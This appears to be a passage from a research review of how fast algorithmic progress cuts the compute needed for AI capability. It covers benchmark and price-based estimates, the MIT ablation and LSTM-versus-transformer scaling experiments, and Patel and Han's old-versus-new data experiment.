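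A score of 65 in September 2026 was therefore a much harder target than the one in the forecasts. Read literally, the forecasts would probably be wrong, but only because the test changed. To judge them fairly, someone would have to run recent small models on the 2025 version of the index and estimate the compute that went into them.

Other evidence shows small models kept catching up with larger ones. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, scored 52, one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. But a small model can take a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. If the model uses all 27 billion weights for every prediction, the commenter's 3 × 10²³ FLOP would cover only about 1.9 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of what Qwen2.5-72B trained on. Qwen 3.8 27B probably took more compute than that. It may also be far better than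 the forecasts required, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Putting different tests on one scale

An index of current tests makes it hard to follow progress over many years, because tests that separate today's models are far too hard for older ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the difficulty of the test:

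score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent, with a score of 50 per cent when C equals D. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

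To estimate algorithmic progress, they also needed to know how much capability a developer gains from more compute when the method stays the same. They used

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is the benefit from extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about 6 times.

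The result depends heavily on k, just as the estimate of 3x depends on β. If b still rises by 0.297 a year, LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives a rate of 4.4x, and LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 12x. The rates that Ho and colleagues report for the two families are further apart, at 4x and 20x, because changing k also changes the estimate of b for every model. They couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different, but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

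They also tried several other methods, all using the same capability scale.

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families, following the most capable models | 6x | 1 to 50 |
| k from model families, following the most efficient models | 9x | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, following the most capable | 2.7x | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, following the most efficient | 3.5x | 2.6 to 4.8 |
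| Lines through the cheapest models at each capability | 10x | 2 to 400 |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 20x | 7 to 40 |

The two estimates that take k from all models are probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. The regression includes release date to separate the two effects, but compute and date rise together so closely that the data provide little basis for doing so. The narrow ranges for these estimates reflect only how well the line fits the data and don't account for this possible error.

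Drawing lines through the models that used the least compute is essentially Scher's method with a different measure of capability. Ho and colleagues put the resulting estimate in an appendix because they consider it unreliable. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Scher objects that Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is also weakly supported, because k comes from only 12 models in three families. Both criticisms are fair, and neither method supports a precise figure.

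Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is well below Scher's partly because it follows the best models of each period, while Scher measures catch-up progress. When Ho and colleagues measured catch-up progress directly, they got 10x, much closer to Scher's median of 16x. Their preferred estimate also excludes distilled models, but this doesn't explain the gap, because including them lowered the estimate slightly, to about 5x.

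### From longer tasks to a yearly rate

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

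Whitfill and colleagues first estimated how much extra compute lengthens the horizon when the method stays the same. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that a 1 per cent increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 per cent. The rate of algorithmic progress then follows from

growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon ÷ 0.45) − growth of training compute

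where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly factor. As a rough illustration, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. To achieve this with compute alone, developers would need about 14 times more each year. If they actually used about 4 times more, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5.

The study's own estimate is also 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 37. Epoch AI lists it as 3x. The estimate includes post-training and measures something closer to useful work than predicting Wikipedia text, but it depends on just two model families. One of them, Llama 3.1, gave by far the highest rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so the same family can support a low or a high estimate, depending on the measure of capability and the other models in the comparison. METR's data also consist mainly of models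 that were near the frontier when they came out, so we can learn little from the figure about how much it would cost to reproduce one of them a year later.

Anson Ho had this evidence, including Scher's analysis, when he made his 2026 best guess of 10x a year. He also allowed for gains from post-training, which the published estimates mostly miss. For example, the Epoch AI piece lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. A simple comparison in the same piece suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the improvement corresponds to 2x to 5x a year.

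Ho also gives a reason to doubt 10x a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are not very different. Design changes alone are unlikely to explain a gain that large, so either better data and other factors contributed a great deal or the average rate over those years was lower.

### The price of running a model

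The price of using models has also fallen quickly, and some researchers have used it to estimate algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost between April 2024 and November 2025 to run models on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token available at the time, taking old prices from archived web pages.

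They then estimated how the price changed over time at a fixed score. In the main analysis, they dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but with only 13 data points the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

Estimates based only on the price per token are often much higher. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Scher's version gives a median of 37-fold and a weighted average of 82-fold. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token but use many more tokens, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost of finishing a task.

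To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues had to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. A model's only provider can charge far more than the model costs to run, and may cut the price when a rival appears, even without any technical change. Open-weight models can be run by any hosting company, so their prices should stay closer to computing costs. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by the improvement in hardware left 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, the source of the study's figure of about 3x a year.

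Gundlach and colleagues adjust for hardware by dividing by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. This is slightly inconsistent with their source, whose title describes a 30 per cent rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would give 3.5 and 3.6.

The choice of models makes a much bigger difference. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted rate is 1.9x on AIME and 0.85x on GPQA Diamond, and the latter would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably point out that buyers tend to choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or for abilities outside these tests. But their filter removes the models that show no improvement, which makes a fast trend more likely. The rate also varies with the level of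 performance. Across all models, not just open-weight ones, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure the cost of training. The cost of running a model depends mainly on how many weights take part in each prediction and how many tokens the model produces. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more text, but this raises the cost of training. The price of using models can therefore fall while training costs fall more slowly or even rise.

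Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the figure of 3x for running models but attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them, which then reach standards that used to require a larger and more expensive model. Distillation would also fit the faster fall in prices at high scores, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from distillation or from designs that use only some of their weights at a time. But Byrnes doesn't measure how much distillation contributes, so his claim that it accounts for most of the 3x is a plausible guess. If he is right, the price trend depends on someone continuing to pay for the large models, and the price of the small ones doesn't include that cost.

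### Is the recurring 3x a coincidence?

Estimates based on text prediction, time horizons and the price of running models have come out close to 3x a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed about 4x. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the similar rates for training and running models as agreement, and combines four estimates into one rate. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress without more computing hardware. The efficiency of running models matters most for that question, so Tadepalli gives *The Price of Progress* half the weight.

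| Estimate in the pool | Yearly rate (natural logarithm) | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models, GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 3.2x | 1/2 |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale, from experiments | 0.09 | 1.1x | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. It is a reasonable input for a study of how cheaply AI systems can do research, but a poor estimate of how fast training costs fall, because half of it comes from the price of running models and another sixth counts only part of the gain found in one set of experiments. The estimates for language models and image recognition use similar statistical methods, so any flaw in those methods could affect both.

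The pool also leaves out the higher estimates. It doesn't include Scher's analysis, and Tadepalli uses *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the time-horizon study elsewhere but not for this rate. The geometric mean of the estimates from the 2024 language-model study and the time-horizon study, the preferred Rosetta Stone estimate and Scher's median would be about 5.5x. This average isn't a better estimate, since it also mixes different quantities, but it shows how much the result depends on which estimates are pooled.

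The agreement at 3x is weaker than it looks, because the estimates should not all be equal. If better pre-training alone gives 3x a year, a measure that also includes post-training should give more. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training alone, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3x for pre-training would give 9x, which is close to Ho's best guess but well above the 3.5x from time horizons, which is meant to cover both. The estimates also cover different periods and types of model.

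Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about three of these figures: the 2024 study's, Amodei's and the one in *The Price of Progress*. He argues that they describe three different things, and that Amodei may be counting some hardware gains as algorithmic ones. Byrnes says he is not an expert and wrote the piece quickly, but his main point does not depend on his explanation of each figure. A fall in the price of answers can't confirm a fall in the compute needed for training when a developer can lower either one by raising the other.

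The wide intervals also make it easy to find estimates consistent with 3x a year. The intervals for the 2024 study, the time-horizon study and the price of running models on GPQA Diamond all contain both 3x and 5x. For catch-up progress, the two direct estimates from recent models are 10x and 16x. Both probably overstate the rate, because newer models are better tuned to the tests and can use more computing on each answer. 3x is therefore a cautious assumption for recent catch-up progress, rather than a figure that several independent measurements have confirmed.

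## What do controlled experiments find, and do the gains depend on scale?

The estimates so far come from models that different developers trained in different ways. In a controlled experiment, one researcher trains all the models and changes one thing at a time. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran a series of such experiments to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had calculated from published models. In small models, the innovations they tested explained very little of the gain. They concluded that most of it comes from a few changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. If they are right, the yearly rate depends partly on how fast developers were scaling up their training runs.

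### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a working system to measure how much that part contributes. The MIT group took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component for an alternative, and retrained it. They trained each version at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

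| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Correcting the weights with AdamW instead of the older method, SGD | 1.67x |
| Encoding word positions by rotation instead of with fixed sine waves | 1.44x |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09x |
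| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

None of these changes gives a 2x gain on its own, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The group built a "retro" transformer with the older function, rescaling, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, and measured a gain of 7.9 times, while the product of the individual gains is 21.7.

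The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model suit each other. An old component may work badly among new ones even if it worked well in its original design, so replacing only that component overstates how much the new one helped historically. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. By that measure, the four changes to the transformer fall only about a quarter short of their predicted gain. Either way, multiplying the speed-ups in a list of papers is an unreliable way to estimate progress.

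### Speed-ups that shrink on a second test

Published speed-ups are often too high. AdamW is an optimiser, the procedure that turns the measured error into a correction for each weight. It has been the standard choice for years, and researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming a speed-up of about 2x. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these replacements with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimiser's settings separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

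Many earlier comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. When Wen and colleagues tuned just the learning rate in a widely copied recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million weights. A researcher who tuned a new optimiser but left AdamW on that recipe could therefore report a 2x gain even if the new optimiser was no better. The paper that introduced the SOAP optimiser was one of the few earlier ones to tune AdamW separately, and it claimed a 1.4x speed-up, close to what Wen and colleagues measured. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that should be tuned for a strong AdamW baseline. It adds that comparisons can also favour AdamW, because a new optimiser may do badly with settings chosen for AdamW.

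Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining gain depends on scale. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimisers' advantage fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest. From fitted curves, they predict that Muon, one of the best new optimisers, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes such declines to settings that were not adjusted properly as the models grew. Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights under the paper's rules for adjusting those settings, but the advantage quickly disappeared under the wrong rules.

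Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 per cent change in loss can change the estimated compute by 40 per cent, because loss falls so slowly with compute. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They found that the ranking of optimisers changed with the length of training and the amount of text per step, and that AdamW caught up with some of its rivals in longer runs. The evidence against a general 2x speed-up is good, but it does not show whether the true gain at large scale is nearer 1.1x or 1.4x.

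### An LSTM against a transformer

The MIT group found that gains depended much more on scale when it compared whole designs, in this case LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token. The group trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older data-centre chip.

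For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove. They then fitted a power law to the rest:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
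| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

On a graph with logarithmic axes, each power law is a straight line with slope −α. The lines for the two transformers are almost parallel, so the group treats the improvements made to the transformer after 2017 as worth about the same at every scale. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter, so the gap between it and the transformers grows with compute.

The fitted values show how fast it grows. Let g be the compute-equivalent gain of the retro transformer over the LSTM, so that an LSTM needs g × C to match a transformer trained with C. Setting the two losses equal gives

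39.7 × (g × C)^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

and solving for g gives

g = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 4.5.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14x |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62x |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280x |
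| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300x |

Neither design changes from row to row. Developers can raise the gain from 14x to 1,300x by training larger models, without inventing anything new.

### Dividing compute between weights and text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to several mistakes, such as using very small models and not counting some of the weights.

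The MIT group calculated the effect of this change rather than testing it in experiments. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct and used it to compute the loss under each recommendation. For a run of 10²² FLOP, the older formulas give about 41 billion weights and 40 billion training tokens, while the newer ones give about 5 billion weights and 320 billion tokens.

The two recommendations work about equally well at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but above that, the older one wastes more compute as training runs get larger. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the newer one reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute, and at 10²³ the formula gives a factor of about 7. The correction therefore saved the largest developers a lot of compute, but almost none for someone training at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice until the newer advice appeared,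 but for many models nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the size.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

The group then combined these results to estimate the total gain since 2012 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by the older advice | 352x |
| From the older advice to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x |
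| All other changes | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The factor of 2.6 combines the 1.33 measured for later changes to the transformer with a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token. The group took the second figure from other studies. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent.

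Spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the 3,360x total is equivalent to 2.1x a year. The group compares this with the 2.8x a year in the 2024 study of language models. This comparison overstates the difference, because the 22,000x total covers only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, 3,360x would be about 2.5x a year and 22,000x about 3x. The remaining difference could come from innovations left out of the reconstruction, such as better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, or from errors in the fitted exponents.

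At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the group estimates a total gain of only about 20x over eleven years. This is 1.3x a year, slightly slower than the 1.4x improvement in hardware. The same inventions can therefore yield gains of 2.1x a year for a developer training the largest models and 1.3x for someone training very small ones.

The figures have changed between versions of the study. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference gives a total of 6,930x, about twice the latest figure. The conclusion that scale-dependent changes dominate is the same in both versions, so it is easier to believe than either total.

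### Progress compared with what?

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Suppose developers train a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts every year, keeping the design fixed but using 4.1 times more compute each time, which is the historical trend for notable models. The design's gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so the measured rate of progress in that comparison is zero.

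In the worked example, the retro transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.328, so multiplying C by 4.1 multiplies the gain by 4.1^0.328, or about 1.59. An analyst who measured progress against LSTMs would report 59 per cent a year for as long as budgets kept growing 4.1-fold a year, even if researchers had stopped inventing new methods.

Byrnes uses a similar thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the estimate of 3x a year is mostly an artefact. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, after the switch to the transformer, have produced a total gain of less than 10x, or roughly 30 per cent a year. This rough guess excludes better data, methods for handling longer passages and most post-training.

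The zero in the comparison with an ordinary transformer is less certain, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a 2x gain at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage of these designs grows as a power of compute. To test the prediction, the study built a model with 17.5 billion weights, which needed less than a seventh of the compute of an ordinary equivalent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and another study that estimates a gain of 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

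A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which announced the MIT study, suggests that some comparisons understate the gain from mixture-of-experts models. These models need more text for each weight in use than the older design, but the comparisons give both the same ratio of text to weights. The commenter reads another study as showing a gain of 3x when one-eighth of the weights are in use and 6x when one thirty-second are. If these higher figures are right, the reconstruction underestimates total progress at large scale, and even more of that progress depends on compute.

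### How far can tiny models be trusted?

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, about a thousandth the size of many models that developers now consider small. Anson Ho notes in a newsletter piece for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and he calls it heroic to extend the results by five orders of magnitude or more. The comparison at 10²² FLOP extends the LSTM's line even further, because the matching LSTM in the worked example would need 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Nobody knows whether such a model would still follow the line.

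Small changes in the slopes have large effects over that distance. When the group varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or from 1.8x to 2.6x a year over eleven years. Some evidence also suggests that the lines separate too quickly. The study cites an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that the transformer's advantage is 20x to 50x at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the fitted lines for the retro transformer and the LSTM give about 130x.

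The reported uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, but this describes only how closely the points follow the line. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each of five optimisers. They found that very different combinations of constants explained the same runs almost equally well, so they advise against comparing optimisers by separately fitted exponents. The MIT group's formula has fewer constants that could be confused in this way, since it uses one measure of scale and fixes the irreducible loss at 1.9. The LSTM and transformer exponents also differ by far more than the scatter around the lines can explain, so the difference is probably real within the range tested.

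Poor tuning is a more serious threat because the LSTM may be a weak baseline, the same problem that misled researchers about optimisers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The group did try to strengthen the LSTM, and found that two layers did worse than one and that dropping a traditional safeguard against memorising the training data reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size could still narrow the gap or change the slopes.

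The study also leaves out many innovations. A reply to Byrnes, titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that it tests only six out of more than 40, and lists many that the developers of recent Chinese models have described. One of the study's authors answered that most of these came after 2023, while the study was meant to explain an estimate that ends in that year. This is a fair defence of the historical account, but it means the 2.1x a year is weak evidence of the current rate. The reply also counts Muon as a 2x improvement, well above what Wen and colleagues or Qiu and colleagues found.

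The group didn't test better data or post-training. Anson Ho thinks both data and scale dependence matter, and notes that models have improved over the last year without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only when training compute grows can't explain this improvement.

### What this means for costs

The experiments measure compute, and the MIT group did not use them to forecast training prices, so the consequences for costs are an inference. Once a developer has switched to the transformer, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls only when someone finds a further improvement. Training larger transformers increases their advantage over the obsolete design they replaced, but doesn't reduce that compute. A yearly rate that includes this growing advantage will therefore overstate how quickly the fixed capability gets cheaper.

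Forethought estimates from an earlier version of the study that the total gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400x for a developer whose compute grew with the historical trend, but 155x for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains equal about 3.5x and 1.9x a year. Even the lower rate comes largely from the one-time switch away from the LSTM.

Excluding the switch to transformers gives a better estimate of the savings for someone who already used them in 2017. In the latest version of the study, later design changes and mixture-of-experts together give a gain of about 2.6x by 2023. Chinchilla scaling adds almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a further factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The total gain over six years is therefore between 2.6x and about 10x, or roughly 1.2x to 1.5x a year. With hardware improving 1.4x a year, the cost of a fixed capability would have fallen by a factor of about 1.7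 to 2 each year, instead of 4.2. Someone with a small budget would be near the lower end of that range.

These rates are probably too low for a real developer, who can also use better data and newer post-training. But the simpler check in the 2024 study of language models gave rates of 2.0x and 1.7x a year, also well below 3x. Forethought draws a similar conclusion about proposals to cap the size of training runs. If most gains depend on scale, there is less reason to expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold every year, and a fixed cap would stay effective longer.

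The main evidence against such low rates is the direct measurements of catch-up progress. Those estimates of 10x and 16x a year hold capability fixed, so growing budgets at the frontier can't explain them. If they are even roughly right, most of the recent saving must come from things the MIT group did not test, such as better data, distillation and post-training, or from newer models being better prepared for the tests.

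## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Better data is probably the largest part of what the MIT experiments left out. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han tried to measure its contribution by training small models on old and new text with old and new methods. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models.

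### Old recipes on new text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe (the model's design, optimiser and training settings) and one public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later corpora come from much larger web scrapes and use more sophisticated filtering, such as a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

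Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of weights to find the best split of compute between model size and amount of text for that recipe and corpus. They couldn't compare the models by their error in predicting text, because the prediction task differs between corpora. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. The gain is the compute the older version needed to reach a given score, divided by the least compute the newer version needed to reach it.

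| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| New corpus | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Both, measured together | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | about 44x | 1.88x | |

The rate for recipes is close to the 1.2x to 1.5x a year that the MIT results imply for transformers after 2017. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate but few other settings, so they expect the uncertainty about recipes to be larger than the table shows.

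Newer corpora weren't always better. Training on the Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and computer code, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where its greater size would matter.

Dataset size hardly mattered in these runs. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than OpenWebText contains. The factor of 12.0 therefore mostly reflects which text the models were trained on. A larger developer would also benefit from having more text.

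### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and corpora as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a formula that predicts each score by adding a fixed number of points for the recipe to a fixed number for the corpus. The formula accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The other 12 per cent includes noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus, which are hard to tell apart with only one run per combination.

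If the separate compute gains from the recipe and the corpus multiplied, the newest pair would need about 44 times less compute than the oldest. But the joint rate of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over six years. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26x, which is above the joint range's high end of 20x. The joint rate comes from comparing the 2019 and 2025 pairs directly, according to a footnote, which gives no reason for the gap.

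Gains in test scores can add up even when the equivalent gains in compute don't multiply, because the amount of compute a point is worth depends on how quickly the score rises with compute. Suppose that at a fixed compute budget, a new recipe adds 5.7 points, a new corpus adds 10.8, and the two together add 16.5. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 10 points, the recipe is worth 10^0.57, or about 3.7 times the compute, and the corpus is worth 10^1.08, or about 12 times. At the same slope, the pair would be worth about 45 times. But if the score with both rises by 14 points for each tenfold increase, the pair is worth only 10^(16.5/14), or about 15 times, because a smaller cut in compute brings its score back down to the old level.

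These scores are invented, but they show that a moderately steeper curve for the newest pair would reconcile the results. An interaction could do the same. The joint gain depends heavily on how the newest recipe performs on the newest corpus, and a formula can fit 49 combinations well on average while missing that one. The experiment therefore supports independence only in the limited sense that better text helps most recipes, which doesn't justify multiplying the gains.

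It also means that data has no single share of the total gain. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, changing the corpus first gives 12x from data and another 1.25x from the recipe, while changing the recipe first gives 3.7x from the recipe and about 4x from data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain if the corpus changes first and 52 per cent if the recipe does.

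### Why the joint rate is only 1.57x

Patel and Han's joint rate is below the 2024 language-model study's central estimate of 3x and near the bottom of its 1.5x to 64x interval. They give several reasons for the lower rate. Some improvements, such as extra normalisation steps that keep training stable, may help only in larger models or with longer passages. The experiment used the same tokenizer throughout, so it missed any gains from better ways of dividing text into tokens. It used representative recipes and corpora, which may not have been the best of their year, and it left out synthetic text, expert-written examples and material from new sources. OLMES also measures something different from text prediction, and models trained on different data would probably do best on a programming test.

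Most of these reasons suggest that the true rate is higher, but the gain from data could shrink with scale. Patel and Han think that a small model needs carefully selected text because it can absorb so little, whereas a large one can also learn from mediocre text. A strict filter also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times, which works less well than using a bigger corpus of lower average quality. They add that much research on models has made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and that a comparison of small runs captures little of this benefit.

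### Better text, or better use of it?

Beren Millidge had proposed a very similar experiment a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, and expected the datasets to account for most of the difference in performance. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though he considers their designs and training setups practically identical. He attributes nearly all of the improvement to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people care about, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

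Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child drilled for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one. He thinks Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He says the argument is based on experience rather than detailed evidence. If he is right, a developer with an unusual task may save much less than the test scores suggest.

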